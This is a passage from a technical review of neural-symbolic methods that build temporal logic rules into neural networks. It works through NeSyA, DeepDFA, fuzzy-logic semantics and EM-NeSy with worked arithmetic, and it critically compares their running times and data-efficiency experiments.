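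Kong and colleagues warn that a language model that is free to use a solver may answer without calling it, translate the problem wrongly, or ignore the result. They count tool use as a legitimate way to combine networks with symbols, but want the surrounding system to make the solver's check compulsory. That would prevent the model from skipping the solver or ignoring its result, but a mistranslated problem could still pass the check.

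### The questions in dispute

The three positions lead to different predictions on five questions.

- How much data does a built-in rule save? Advocates expect a large saving where examples are scarce. Sutton's argument implies that the advantage will shrink as data and computation grow. The answer depends on whether the rival is an untrained network, a pretrained one, or one with access to the same rule.
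- Who supplies the rule? If an expert can write it in a minute, it is almost free. If a system has to learn it from examples, the data that it uses for this count against the saving.
- Do the symbols mean what their names say? Training through a rule carries the risk of reasoning shortcuts, while a pretrained model brings meanings from general use, which may not match those of a particular factory or hospital.
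- Can people use what they read? A rule, a program's log and an edited vector all give a person something to inspect. Whether that person then catches more errors is something to measure with people.
- What does pretraining replace? It could make it unnecessary to train a perception network, to write the rule, or both. Stein and colleagues argue only for the first, and regard finding the right symbols and program as the main problem still to solve.

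## How a temporal rule becomes part of a network, and what it costs

*NeSyA* computes the exact probability that a series obeys its rule, and uses any difference between that probability and the label to correct each reading. A series of two images is short enough to work through the arithmetic by hand.

### From readings to a probability

Suppose the perception network gives the first image probabilities of 0.8 for "tired", 0.3 for "blocked" and 0.6 for "fast", and the second image 0.7, 0.9 and 0.3. These numbers come from an example by Manginas and colleagues. In the automaton for the driver rule, moving from "clear" to "warned" requires "tired or blocked", and staying in "warned" requires "not fast, and tired or blocked".

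The layer starts by computing the probability of each formula for each image, using weighted model counting. For the first image, three combinations of truth values satisfy "not fast, and tired or blocked":

- tired but not blocked: 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.224
- blocked but not tired: 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.024
- both: 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.096

The total is 0.344. Multiplying the probabilities this way assumes that the three symbols are independent once the image is known. Marra and colleagues point out that this is a modelling choice and other neural-symbolic systems let symbols depend on one another directly.

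Listing every combination soon becomes impractical, because *n* symbols have 2^*n* combinations. *NeSyA* therefore uses knowledge compilation. Once, before training, a program rewrites each formula as a circuit in which no two alternatives joined by "or" can both be true and the parts joined by "and" share no symbols. For example, "tired or blocked" becomes "tired, or else not tired but blocked". The program then replaces "and" with multiplication and "or" with addition, so the probability is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86. Multiplying by 0.4 for "not fast" gives 0.344, as before. Each evaluation takes time proportional to the size of the circuit.

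The results for each image fill a transition matrix, which gives the probability of moving from any state to any other.

| Image and starting state | To "clear" | To "warned" | To "violated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First image, from "clear" | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0 |
| First image, from "warned" | 0.056 | 0.344 | 0.6 |
| First image, from "violated" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second image, from "clear" | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0 |
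| Second image, from "warned" | 0.021 | 0.679 | 0.3 |
| Second image, from "violated" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row adds up to 1, because any combination of truth values allows exactly one move out of a state.

The automaton starts in "clear" with certainty. After each image, the new probability of a state is the sum, over all the old states, of the old state's probability times the probability of the move. After the first image the probabilities are 0.14 for "clear", 0.86 for "warned" and 0 for "violated". After the second they are:

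- "clear": 0.14 × 0.03 + 0.86 × 0.021 = 0.022
- "warned": 0.14 × 0.97 + 0.86 × 0.679 = 0.720
- "violated": 0.86 × 0.3 = 0.258

Adding "clear" and "warned" gives 0.742, the probability that the series obeys the rule. (One line of the paper misprints 0.7197 as 0.7179, but its total is correct.) This can be checked directly. Two images can break the rule only if the first shows a tired driver or a blocked road and the second shows a fast car. The probability of that is 0.86 × 0.3 = 0.258, and 1 − 0.258 = 0.742.

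The automaton saves a great deal of computation on longer series. Thirty images with three symbols each have 8^30, or about 10^27, possible combinations of truth values. Manginas and colleagues prove that the probability of each state equals the sum of the probabilities of all the combinations that lead to it. The layer computes these sums with 30 multiplications by a three-by-three matrix, because only the automaton's current state matters about the past.

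### From the label back to the images

Training uses binary cross-entropy, a standard loss for yes-or-no labels. If the label is "obeys", the loss is −ln 0.742, or 0.30. If the label is "broken", it is −ln 0.258, or 1.35.

Take the second case. Write *t* and *b* for the first image's probabilities of "tired" and "blocked", and *f* for the second image's probability of "fast". The probability that the series breaks the rule is

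*V* = (*t* + *b* − *tb*) · *f*.

The derivative of *V* is 0.86 with respect to *f*, (1 − *b*)*f* = 0.21 with respect to *t*, and (1 − *t*)*f* = 0.06 with respect to *b*. The loss is −ln *V*, so dividing each derivative by *V* gives the rate at which the loss falls as that probability rises: 3.33 for "fast", 0.81 for "tired" and 0.23 for "blocked". Ordinary backpropagation then uses these rates to compute the gradients for the perception network's weights. The other three readings, such as whether the car was fast in the first image, receive no correction because they make no difference to the verdict.

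"Fast" gets the largest correction because the rule can't have been broken without it. The correction to "tired" is three and a half times the correction to "blocked", only because the network already gave "tired" the higher probability. If the driver was in fact alert and the road was blocked, this series reinforces the mistake, and the network needs other series to fix it.

### Two other automaton layers

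*DeepDFA* also multiplies state probabilities by matrices, but Umili and colleagues build it on a simpler automaton that expects exactly one symbol at each step. The driver rule doesn't fit this format, since a tired driver can meet a blocked road. A developer can make it fit by treating each of the eight combinations of truth values as a symbol of its own. Each combined symbol *j* then has a fixed matrix *T_j* of zeros and ones that records where the automaton goes from each state. If *p_j* is the probability of that symbol, the update is

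new state probabilities = Σ_j *p_j* · (old state probabilities × *T_j*).

If the *p_j* are products of the three readings used above, this gives the same transition matrices as *NeSyA*, and the answer is again 0.742.

The developer can leave out combinations that never occur. In CAVIAR, a set of surveillance videos, nine symbols describe what two people are doing and whether they are close together. These symbols allow 512 combinations, but Umili and colleagues needed only 32, because many combinations, such as one person walking and running at once, are impossible.

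Combined symbols also have an advantage, because a network can assign probabilities to whole combinations. Suppose the input shows that exactly one of "tired" and "blocked" is true, but not which one. The network can assign 0.5 to "tired but not blocked" and 0.5 to "blocked but not tired", so "tired or blocked" correctly has probability 1. Treating the two symbols as independent, each with probability 0.5, would give 0.75.

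The matrices in *DeepDFA* are ordinary network parameters. To insert a known rule, the developer sets them to zeros and ones and freezes them. If they are left unfrozen, training can adjust them, so the same layer could in principle hold a rule with uncertain moves or learn a rule from data, neither of which *NeSyA* supports.

Umili and colleagues extend the method to reinforcement learning by adding another matrix that assigns an output to each state. The layer predicts a reward at every step, and the difference between the predicted and received rewards is used to train the perception network. The part of the agent that chooses actions receives the state probabilities along with the current image, so it has a record of what the agent has already collected.

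This works poorly if rewards are rare. For the task "visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door in any order", the automaton has eight states, and if the agent is rewarded only for finishing the task, seven of them have the same output. A failed episode then reveals almost nothing about which item is which. Umili and colleagues therefore also tried rewards that depend on how far the automaton is from its final state, which divides the eight states into four groups. The method is also hard to combine with the many reinforcement-learning algorithms that train repeatedly on stored experience. The stored state probabilities come from an earlier version of the perception network and may be wrong by the time the algorithm reuses them. Umili and colleagues leave those algorithms to future work.

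The fuzzy automaton that Umili, Capobianco and De Giacomo introduced in 2023 follows the same steps with different arithmetic. It treats being in a state as a logical "or" over the moves into that state, and it evaluates "or" as *x* + *y* − *xy*. In the driver example, the two moves into "warned" at the second image contribute 0.136 and 0.584. They can't both happen, so the correct total is their sum, 0.720. The fuzzy formula subtracts an overlap that doesn't exist and gives 0.640. After two images, the three state values add up to 0.92 instead of 1. A later version, which Andreoni and colleagues use in their comparisons, rescales the values at every step.

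### Evaluating the formula directly

In *Time to Reason*, Andreoni and colleagues treat the LTLf formula as an arithmetic expression instead of using an automaton. They replace each logical operator with an operation on values between 0 and 1, and compare three sets of operations.

| Semantics | *x* and *y* | *x* or *y* |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | the smaller of the two | the larger of the two |
| Product | *xy* | *x* + *y* − *xy* |
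| Łukasiewicz | *x* + *y* − 1, but at least 0 | *x* + *y*, but at most 1 |

"Not *x*" is 1 − *x* in all three, and "if *x* then *y*" means "not *x*, or *y*". "Always" combines the values at all remaining steps with "and", and "eventually" combines them with "or".

Suppose the rule is "always, if *a* then eventually *b*", and in a three-step series the network assigns *a* the values 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2 and *b* the values 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. Evaluation starts with the innermost part of the formula and works outwards.

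| Part of the formula | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Whole series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel: eventually *b* | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | |
| Gödel: if *a*, then eventually *b* | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| Product: eventually *b* | 0.811 | 0.79 | 0.7 | |
| Product: if *a*, then eventually *b* | 0.849 | 0.979 | 0.94 | 0.78 |

A two-state automaton is enough to compute the exact probability. It is "waiting" if some *a* has not yet been followed by a *b*, and "settled" otherwise. If the readings are independent, the probability of "settled" is 0.28 after the first step, 0.476 after the second and 0.814 after the third, which is the exact answer.

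Gödel semantics gives 0.70 because it keeps only the lowest of the three step values, which here equals the last value of *b*. The result is a score, not a probability. Product semantics comes closer, and its value for each single step in the table is the exact probability. Its error comes from "always", which multiplies the three step values as though the steps were independent. The steps are dependent because a *b* at the last step satisfies all three at once, so the chance that all three hold is higher than the product of their separate chances.

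Product semantics is exact whenever no reading appears twice in the formula written out step by step. Each reading occurs only once in the driver rule, which pairs "tired or blocked" in each image with "fast" in the next. Product semantics gives 0.742 for the two-image series and agrees with *NeSyA* at any length, so the automaton does not make the calculation more accurate for this rule.

The same property explains why, as Andreoni and colleagues prove, product semantics can give different values to temporal formulas that are equivalent in classical logic. For example, "*a* weak-until *b*" means that *a* holds up to the first *b*, or forever if there is none, which is classically equivalent to "*a* until *b*, or always *a*". For *a* = (0.5, 0.4) and *b* = (0.6, 0.7), product semantics gives 0.764 for the first formula and 0.792 for the second, which mentions *a* twice. A developer who rewrites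 a rule without changing its logical meaning could therefore change the model's output. Exact probabilities don't have this problem, and neither does Gödel semantics, which preserves all the standard equivalences between the temporal operators.

### Which readings receive a correction

Gödel semantics has a much more serious weakness in training. If *x* is smaller than *y*, their minimum is *x*, so its derivative is 1 with respect to *x* and 0 with respect to *y*. Similarly, the maximum has derivative 1 with respect to the larger value and 0 with respect to the smaller. A temporal formula under Gödel semantics consists entirely of minima, maxima and negations, so the chain rule follows a single path from the result back to a single reading. Except in exact ties, only one image receives a correction, however long the series is.

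Under product semantics, the derivative of *xy* with respect to *x* is *y*, and the derivative of *x* + *y* − *xy* is 1 − *y*. These are zero only when *y* is exactly 0 or 1, respectively, so nearly every reading receives some correction. The table gives the derivative of the result with respect to each reading in the three-step example.

| Reading | Value | Gödel | Product | Exact probability | Łukasiewicz |
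|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, step 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.17 | −0.14 | 0 |
| *a*, step 2 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.17 | −0.05 | 0 |
| *a*, step 3 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.14 | 0 |
| *b*, step 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0 |
| *b*, step 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0 |
| *b*, step 3 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0 |

The product column is fairly close to the exact one, except for the second value of *a*. In the Gödel column, everything falls on the last *b*. If the network has misread the first *a*, a Gödel layer will instead change the reading of the last *b*, which may have been right.

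Łukasiewicz semantics does worst here. Its "or" reaches the maximum of 1 at every step, so the rule comes out fully true and no reading receives any correction, even if the label is "broken". Its "always" has the opposite problem. Over *n* steps, it comes out fully false and passes no correction unless the average value is above (*n* − 1)/*n*. Andreoni and colleagues cite a result that only 1/*n*! of all possible inputs meet this condition, or one in 3.6 million for ten steps. An untrained network's outputs are mostly middling, so they will almost never meet it. These differences probably explain why, of the three, only product semantics learned the symbols reliably on larger rules.

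Even with product semantics or exact probabilities, a network can learn almost nothing from long series that break an "always" rule. If the network gives each of 200 steps a 0.9 probability of satisfying the rule, the product is below one in a billion. A series labeled "broken" then has almost no loss, even if the network has located the violation in the wrong place. Series labeled "obeys" do not have this problem, because their loss is −ln of the product, whose derivative with respect to each factor *x* is −1/*x* regardless of the series' length. Early in training on a long "always" rule, nearly all the learning therefore comes from the series that obey it.

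### Why exact inference can be expensive

Exact weighted model counting is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as difficult as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. No known method does it quickly for every formula. Knowledge compilation does most of the work once, before training. But Marra and colleagues note that the compiled circuit can be exponentially larger than the formula, in which case building it, storing it and evaluating it thousands of times may all take too much time or memory.

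Temporal rules bring a further difficulty, because the automaton's size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. For a formula of length *n*, that means roughly 2^(2^*n*) states, which exceeds four billion at *n* = 5. Umili and colleagues reply that the automaton is often quite small in practice and that good tools exist for building it. Both points are true of single short rules. But when a developer joins several rules with "and", the automaton has to track the state of each, so four rules with three states each can need up to 81 states.

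Andreoni and colleagues measured this growth by joining one to four Declare patterns and timing the rule component over one epoch (one pass through the training data). On one set of handwritten-digit tasks, *NeSyA* took 0.15 seconds with one pattern, 0.88 with three and 10.38 with four. Evaluating the formula directly never took more than 0.07 seconds, because the running time depends on the length of the formula, not on the size of an automaton.

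### Measured running times

The table lists the main comparisons. DeepStochLog is a neural-symbolic language based on probabilistic grammars. In the digit tasks, each class is one kind of image.

| Task | What the time covers | Times |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, hardest pattern, 30 images | one training update on 16 series | *NeSyA* 0.08 s, DeepStochLog about 30 s |
| Driving, simplest pattern, 15 images | one training update on one series | *NeSyA* 0.02 s, DeepProbLog 140 s |
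| Digits, four classes, 200 steps | rule component, one epoch | direct product evaluation 0.008 s, fuzzy automaton 3.69 s, *NeSyA* 5.89 s |
| Digits, eight classes, 200 steps | rule component, one epoch | direct product evaluation 1.57 s, fuzzy automaton 23.84 s, *NeSyA* 32.58 s |

The driving comparisons are the easiest to interpret because *NeSyA*, DeepStochLog and DeepProbLog all compute the same exact probabilities. *NeSyA*'s speed-ups of almost 400 and 7,000 times therefore involve no loss of accuracy and come entirely from organising the calculation around an automaton.

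In the digit tasks, direct evaluation is about 700 times faster than *NeSyA* with four classes, but only 21 times faster with eight. The main reason is probably the operators in each rule rather than the number of classes. The four-class rule uses only "always" and "eventually", which a graphics processor can compute for all the time steps in one operation. The eight-class rule uses patterns of the form "*B* cannot occur before *A*", which need "until", and the program evaluates "until" by looping backwards through the series one step at a time. The running time for the eight-class rule therefore grows from 0.16 seconds at 20 steps to 1.57 seconds at 200, while the time for the four-class rule hardly changes.

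These figures also exclude the time spent building the automaton, which would widen the gap, and running the perception network, which would narrow it in relative terms. At 200 steps, each epoch covers 800 training series with three images per step, so every method also has to pass 480,000 images through the network. Over the 30 epochs of training, the rule component takes about 16 minutes with *NeSyA* and 47 seconds with direct evaluation. That difference would matter to a researcher running hundreds of experiments, but it would matter little to a company training one model.

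Running times also depend on how well the code is written. Manginas and colleagues found *NeSyA* much faster than the fuzzy automaton: on their hardest pattern, training took 3.8 minutes rather than 86.6. Andreoni and colleagues found *NeSyA* slower, but they used a version of the fuzzy automaton that processes many series at once and wrote their own version of *NeSyA*, which probably accounts for much of the reversal. Their earlier system, *T-ILR*, took 8.04 seconds per epoch on the eight-class task at 200 steps, while their new code took 0.47 seconds for the same Gödel semantics. A gap of two or three times between systems from different groups is therefore weak evidence about the methods themselves.

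### Training without a gradient through the rule

In all the layers described so far, the correction passes backwards through the rule's arithmetic. *EM-NeSy* (Seibt, De Raedt and Marra, 2026) avoids this step with expectation-maximization, a statistical method for learning when some variables are hidden. The rule component calculates how probable each symbol is, given the network's readings and the known label. The network then trains on these probabilities, as it trains on the revised symbols in abductive learning.

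In the driver example, if the label is "broken", the second image must show a fast car, so the probability of "fast" rises from 0.3 to 1. The first image must show a tired driver or a blocked road, and the probability of at least one of these was 0.86. "Tired" therefore rises to 0.8/0.86 = 0.93, and "blocked" to 0.3/0.86 = 0.35. The other three readings stay as they were.

Seibt and colleagues prove that with exact inference this gives the network the same gradient as the usual method. In the example, as the network raises the probability of "tired", the cross-entropy between its old and revised values falls at a rate of 0.93/0.8 − 0.07/0.2 = 0.81. Differentiating through the automaton gave the same number.

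This method reduces training time and memory because it needs only the final probabilities, whereas backpropagation through a long calculation has to store or recompute the intermediate results. Seibt and colleagues tested it on adding two 100-digit numbers from images of handwritten digits, with only the sum as a label. Training took 8.5 minutes, compared with 36.3 for the usual method with the same kind of inference, and peak memory fell from 90.6 to 35.5 gigabytes.

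On average, the new method got 9.2% of the sums right and the usual one got 11.6%. These low scores are compatible with accurate digit reading, because a sum is correct only if the network reads all 200 digits correctly. A network with 98.9% accuracy on single digits would get only about 11% of the sums right. The new method's results varied widely between runs, however, so in some runs the network probably learned to read digits much less accurately than that.

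The experiment also shows how much the organisation of the calculation matters. DeepStochLog, which also uses exact inference, ran out of time at 15 digits. Seibt and colleagues' method handles 100 digits because addition works column by column, and only the carry passes from one column to the next. Like the state of an automaton, the carry summarises everything about the earlier columns that later ones need.

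Seibt and colleagues also tried a shortcut in which the rule component passes on only the most probable reading of all the digits. With four-digit numbers, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 33.4% and varied enormously between runs. Gödel semantics has a similar weakness because it also relies on one explanation of the label while the network's predictions are still mostly guesses.

### Approximations and the question of scale

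When exact inference is too slow, a developer can approximate it, speed it up or do it less often. Marra and colleagues describe a system for each:

- DPNL searches through the possible symbol values and skips those that can't affect the answer. A variant stops early and returns guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the probability.
- KLay rearranges compiled circuits so that a graphics processor can evaluate many parts at once. The answer stays exact, but the circuit still has to fit in memory.
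- A-NeSI trains a second neural network to imitate the probabilistic inference, so that later queries need only a quick pass through that network.

An exact method that suits the problem can be faster than an approximation. In addition experiments with 15-digit numbers, Seibt and colleagues' exact method took two minutes and got 74.9% of the sums right, while the approximate method A-NeSI took 57.6 minutes and got 55.9% right.

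Sudoku is harder because every digit interacts with many others and there is no small summary like a carry. The task is to judge whether a 9×9 grid of handwritten digits is valid. The exact method in the comparison ran out of time. A-NeSI reached 59.2% accuracy after 73 minutes, and a sampling method that gives partial credit to nearly valid grids reached 53.3% after eight minutes, both low for a yes-or-no question.

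Hardware is another obstacle. *REASON* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured six neural-symbolic systems, five of them built on language models, and found that the symbolic and probabilistic steps took between 35% and 64% of the running time. Graphics processors reached 97% of their peak computing rate on the large, regular matrix multiplications they are designed for, but 15% on logic operations, which access memory irregularly. A chip design specialised for this work was 12 to 50 times faster. The matrix updates in *NeSyA* and *DeepDFA* suit ordinary hardware much better than general logical search does, so the problem should be smaller for short temporal rules.

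A #P-hardness result concerns the worst case over all formulas, and a particular rule may have structure that makes it easy, as addition does. Marra and colleagues therefore call it a misconception when critics conclude from such results that neural-symbolic methods can't scale. They also cite protein design, where an approximate training method handles several thousand interacting amino acids at once.

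Their reply is right about the general claim, but it doesn't guarantee that a fast method exists for any particular rule. The reply is strongest for training, where a rough signal may be enough for the network to learn. Marra and colleagues accept that certifying an output when the model is in use may take much more computation, because a guarantee needs an exact answer or a proven bound. A developer could therefore train the driver model with a fast approximation and leave exact inference for the finished system, which has to evaluate each series only once.

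## Do built-in rules save data on temporal tasks?

In most published experiments on temporal tasks, a model with a built-in rule beats an end-to-end network trained on the same data. This suggests that the rule saves data, but it doesn't show how much. On one task from Andreoni and colleagues, with 800 training series, a model with the rule reaches 95% accuracy and a Transformer reaches 63%. The Transformer would need more than 800 series to catch up, but we can't tell from this result how many more, or whether more data would be enough.

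Measuring how much data built-in rules save requires training sets of several sizes. But in the classification experiments below, Manginas and colleagues, Umili and colleagues, and Andreoni and colleagues each used only one training-set size per task. The reinforcement-learning studies come closer to measuring the saving because they plot reward against the amount of training.

### Surveillance video with eight training sequences

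In the CAVIAR surveillance videos, actors walk around a public space, meet and move on together. The task is to label each frame by whether a pair of people is meeting, moving or doing neither. A convolutional network (CNN), a standard type of image network, classifies a cropped picture of each person as walking, running, active or inactive. A distance calculation adds a symbol for whether the two people are close together. A three-state automaton then turns these symbols into the event.

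Manginas and colleagues compared NeSyA with two end-to-end networks that use the same CNN but pass its output to an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) or a Transformer. They trained on eight sequences (2,675 frames in total) and tested on three (1,842 frames). Umili and colleagues later added DeepDFA to the comparison. The metric is macro F1, which scores each class from 0 to 1 based on missed events and false alarms, then averages the three classes. Each cell gives the mean training score, then the mean test score with its standard deviation over ten runs.

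| Model | Parameters | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.0001 | Learning rate 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeSyA | 258,884 | 0.81; 0.60 ± 0.18 | 0.87; 0.85 ± 0.20 | 0.86; 0.81 ± 0.18 |
| DeepDFA | 258,884 | 0.62; 0.53 ± 0.16 | 0.86; 0.85 ± 0.11 | 0.85; 0.73 ± 0.18 |
| CNN-Transformer | 2,659,767 | 0.72; 0.40 ± 0.10 | 1.00; 0.68 ± 0.16 | 0.97; 0.78 ± 0.14 |
| CNN-LSTM | 399,683 | 0.70; 0.56 ± 0.21 | 0.84; 0.35 ± 0.19 | 0.17; 0.15 ± 0.06 |

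At their best learning rates, NeSyA and DeepDFA, the two models with the rule, both score 0.85, while the Transformer scores 0.78 and the LSTM 0.56. (Umili and colleagues write that the neural baselines do not exceed 0.75, but their own table lists 0.78.) The lead over the LSTM is too large to be noise from the random start of training. The 0.07 lead over the Transformer could be noise, because the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.08, given spreads of 0.20 and 0.14 over ten runs. NeSyA and DeepDFA differ by similar amounts, 0.07 and 0.08, at the other two learning rates, even though they use the same CNN, the same rule and nearly the same arithmetic.

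The ten runs also share the same three test sequences, so the spreads don't measure how much results would vary with different videos. The second table's figures for NeSyA and the two end-to-end networks match the earlier ones exactly, so the table adds only the DeepDFA result and doesn't replicate the others.

Manginas and colleagues had so few sequences that they set none aside for choosing the learning rate, and instead used the best of three test scores for each model. This inflates every model's score, but it seems to have helped the end-to-end networks most. Choosing the rate with the highest training score would give 0.0001 for all four models, with test scores of 0.85 for both models with the rule, 0.68 for the Transformer and 0.35 for the LSTM. So the missing validation set doesn't explain why the models with the rule scored higher.

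The labels are a more serious problem. CAVIAR comes with human annotations, but these differ from the automaton's output on when some events start and end. Manginas and colleagues therefore ran the automaton on the true activities and used its output as the labels. This makes the built-in rule correct in every frame, while the end-to-end networks have to learn the automaton's conventions from eight sequences. If the human annotations were used instead, the rule would sometimes be wrong, and its advantage would probably shrink.

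Manginas and colleagues say the Transformer needs about 2.5 million extra parameters to compete with a three-state rule. But they tried only one size of Transformer, so a smaller one might have done as well or better. They also advise taking the CAVIAR results "with a grain of salt". I think the results show that, with eight sequences, a perfect rule clearly beats an LSTM and probably beats a Transformer.

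### Training on short series and testing on long ones

Umili and colleagues also tested whether models generalize to longer series. They used 20 Declare patterns and images of handwritten zeros and ones, with one label per series. The training set covered every possible symbol sequence of one to five steps, and the test series had 10 or 15 steps. DeepDFA did best on both test sets, slightly ahead of NeSyA and further ahead of the older fuzzy automaton. It also beat an LSTM, a Transformer and a GRU, another type of recurrent network. The paper gives these results only as graphs, so the exact margins are hard to state.

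This experiment provides little evidence about learning from few examples. If each step shows one digit, there are only 62 different sequences of up to five steps, and the training set includes all of them. The end-to-end networks lack information about longer sequences. Many rules give the same answers on every sequence of up to five steps but different answers on longer ones, so more short sequences would not show which rule is right. The model with the built-in rule avoids this problem because it is given the correct rule. The result therefore supports the argument that a written rule carries over to longer sequences, which is a different benefit from needing fewer examples.

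Umili and colleagues ran each model ten times per pattern and kept the seven runs with the highest training accuracy. A developer could do the same, since measuring training accuracy doesn't require test data. But the selection may favour models with rules. It often discards runs where such a model gets stuck misreading the images, because training accuracy is low, but keeps runs where an end-to-end network memorizes its training set.

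The experiments also lack a comparison with a model that must learn the rule but is built to represent an automaton. In the learning-theory calculation earlier, most of the data saving for a simple rule came from knowing that it was some small automaton, without knowing which one. DeepDFA could provide this comparison because its matrices are trainable, but Umili and colleagues leave learning the rule from raw sequences to future work. Their results therefore can't separate the benefit of knowing the exact rule from the benefit of using a model structured as an automaton.

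### Adding labels at every step

An end-to-end network might fail simply because one label per series provides too little information. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Sequence Classification with Relational and Temporal Knowledge*, Lorello, Lippi and Melacci gave their networks far more. They used their LTLZinc generator to create six tasks of 400 series each, with 10 to 20 steps per series and images of digits or clothing. Each task combines statements about single steps with a rule about time. In their worked example, each step shows three digits. The first two must add up to the third at even steps, and all three must differ at odd steps.

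In Lorello and colleagues' model, a CNN classifies the images, a second module determines which statements hold, a third tracks the state of the automaton, and the final state determines the verdict. They built each of the second and third modules either from the known rules or as a small neural network. They trained the model with labels for every image, statement and state as well as for the verdict. The table shows the share of test series for which the model reached the correct verdict, averaged over three runs.

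| Task | Both modules learned | Only the automaton given | Only the statements given | Both given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 91% |
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 50% | 49% | 50% | 63% |
| 4 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 80% | 71% |
| 6 | 48% | 52% | 62% | 76% |

The rules make almost no difference on task 1. On the other five tasks, the fully learned model does no better than guessing, while the model with both sets of rules scores 63% to 76%. The automaton accounts for the whole gain on task 2, the statements matter more on tasks 5 and 6, and tasks 3 and 4 need both.

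I doubt that a shortage of data was the networks' main problem, so I would not read this as a large saving in data. In the worked example, the automaton's next state depends only on its current state and two truth values. A lookup table could learn this rule after seeing each combination once, and 400 series contain about 6,000 labelled steps. Errors from the earlier modules and too little training seem more likely causes. Most models reached their best scores near the end of the 20 epochs, which Lorello and colleagues take as a hint that training was incomplete.

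The models with rules were also hard to train. The CNN's initial predictions were so uncertain for every image that training diverged on all but very simple tasks. Lorello and colleagues therefore trained the CNN on direct image labels for five epochs before connecting it to the rest of the model. So on these tasks, the rules did not remove the need to label individual images, which is the main saving expected from distant supervision. Even after this pretraining, results on task 3 were unstable. One successful run reached 91%, but the average was 63% with a standard deviation of 28 points.

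A further experiment by Lorello and colleagues suggests why. They replaced the CNN with an artificial image reader that always ranked the correct label first, but with a confidence drawn at random from between 90% and 100%. On task 4, this alone made the verdicts no better than guessing. At an average confidence of 95%, the fully correct reading of 30 images has a probability of only 0.95^30, or 21%, and wrong readings share the rest. A reader that sometimes gave a random label with full confidence generally did less harm. A rule layer that works with probabilities therefore needs a perception network that is confident as well as accurate, and such a network may take more data to train.

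### One label per series

Andreoni and colleagues adapted LTLZinc by dropping the statements about single steps and removing every label except the one for the whole series. Each step shows three images drawn from two to eight kinds of digit or clothing, and the rule combines one to four Declare patterns. Each task has 800 training series and 200 test series, each two to ten steps long. In the end-to-end baselines, a GRU or a Transformer replaces the rule layer.

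The table gives sequence accuracy, averaged over two sets of patterns and two sets of images. The fuzzy automaton appears twice because Andreoni and colleagues tested the original 2023 version and a revised one.

| Model | Two kinds | Four kinds | Six kinds | Eight kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct product evaluation | 99.9% | 98.9% | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| NeSyA | 99.9% | 99.0% | 96.9% | 95.7% |
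| Fuzzy automaton, revised | 99.9% | 98.9% | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| Fuzzy automaton, original | 84.1% | 86.5% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Transformer | 99.5% | 90.3% | 89.6% | 88.4% |
| GRU | 87.9% | 87.4% | 87.3% | 85.2% |

With two kinds of image, the Transformer is almost as accurate as the models with the rule, so 800 series are enough and the rule can save little data. With eight kinds, the Transformer makes nearly three times as many errors.

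Scores in the high eighties are also less impressive than they look, because when one label is much more common than the other, a model can do well by always giving that label. On one of the six-kind tasks, the GRU and the original fuzzy automaton both score 85.5%, which is probably the share of the more common label.

In a separate experiment on longer series, Andreoni and colleagues chose rules that keep the two labels closer to balance, and the gap is much wider. With eight kinds of image and 20 steps, direct product evaluation gets 95.3% of series right, the Transformer 63.2% and the GRU 54.0%. At 200 steps, the figures are 94.7%, 53.0% and 56.4%. With four kinds of image, the end-to-end networks do learn something, but the Transformer falls from 80.4% at 20 steps to 67.2% at 200, while the models with the rule stay above 97%.

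This is the clearest advantage for built-in rules in any of these classification experiments, since every model had the same series and labels. Two choices may have widened it. First, the GRU and Transformer replace the rule layer, so they receive only the CNN's class probabilities, at most eight numbers per image, while the baselines on CAVIAR received 64 numbers per person. A rule needs only the class, but an end-to-end network may learn more easily from richer features. Second, Andreoni and colleagues took the learning rate and other settings from an earlier neural-symbolic benchmark and did not tune them for any model.

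Their second reason for thinking that the rule is necessary is that the end-to-end networks' grounding accuracy falls to 17% for the GRU and 19% for the Transformer with eight kinds of image. This comparison is unfair. To score an image, they check whether the number of the CNN's strongest output matches the number of the true class, but they describe no step that first works out which output stands for which class. As in the earlier digit-addition comparison, nothing in an end-to-end network's training makes it number the classes the same way, so it could separate all eight kinds perfectly and still score close to zero.

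The two-kind tasks suggest that something like this happened. The Transformer judged 99.5% of series correctly but named only 70% of images correctly, about what we would expect if seven runs in ten numbered the two kinds the right way round by chance. The rule does give the outputs their names, but low scores on this measure don't show that the networks failed to tell the images apart.

### How a new loss function changed the rankings

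The fuzzy automaton's two rows in the table above differ by about ten points on most tasks. The gap was even larger in the driving experiments of Manginas and colleagues, who used the original code. On series of 30 images, NeSyA scored 100%, 94% and 97% on the three patterns, while the fuzzy automaton scored 98%, 55% and 50%. Half the test series obey the pattern, so 50% is no better than guessing. Manginas and colleagues concluded that exact probabilities give much more robust results than fuzzy logic.

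The revised version, which comes from the LTLZinc code, rescales the state values and trains with binary cross-entropy instead of a loss itself built from fuzzy logic. Andreoni and colleagues ran both versions with the same CNN and training settings. With eight kinds of image, average grounding accuracy was 20% for the original and 89% for the revision, and they found that the new loss accounts for most of the improvement. Much of the apparent weakness of fuzzy logic was therefore probably due to one loss function.

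Some of the difference is real, though. With eight kinds of image and 200 steps, even the revised fuzzy automaton gets 86.3% of series right, compared with 92.9% for NeSyA. But direct product evaluation, which is also a fuzzy method, gets 94.7%.

Lorello and colleagues found no significant difference between the two losses. Their models also learned from labels on images, statements and states, so the loss on the final verdict probably mattered less.

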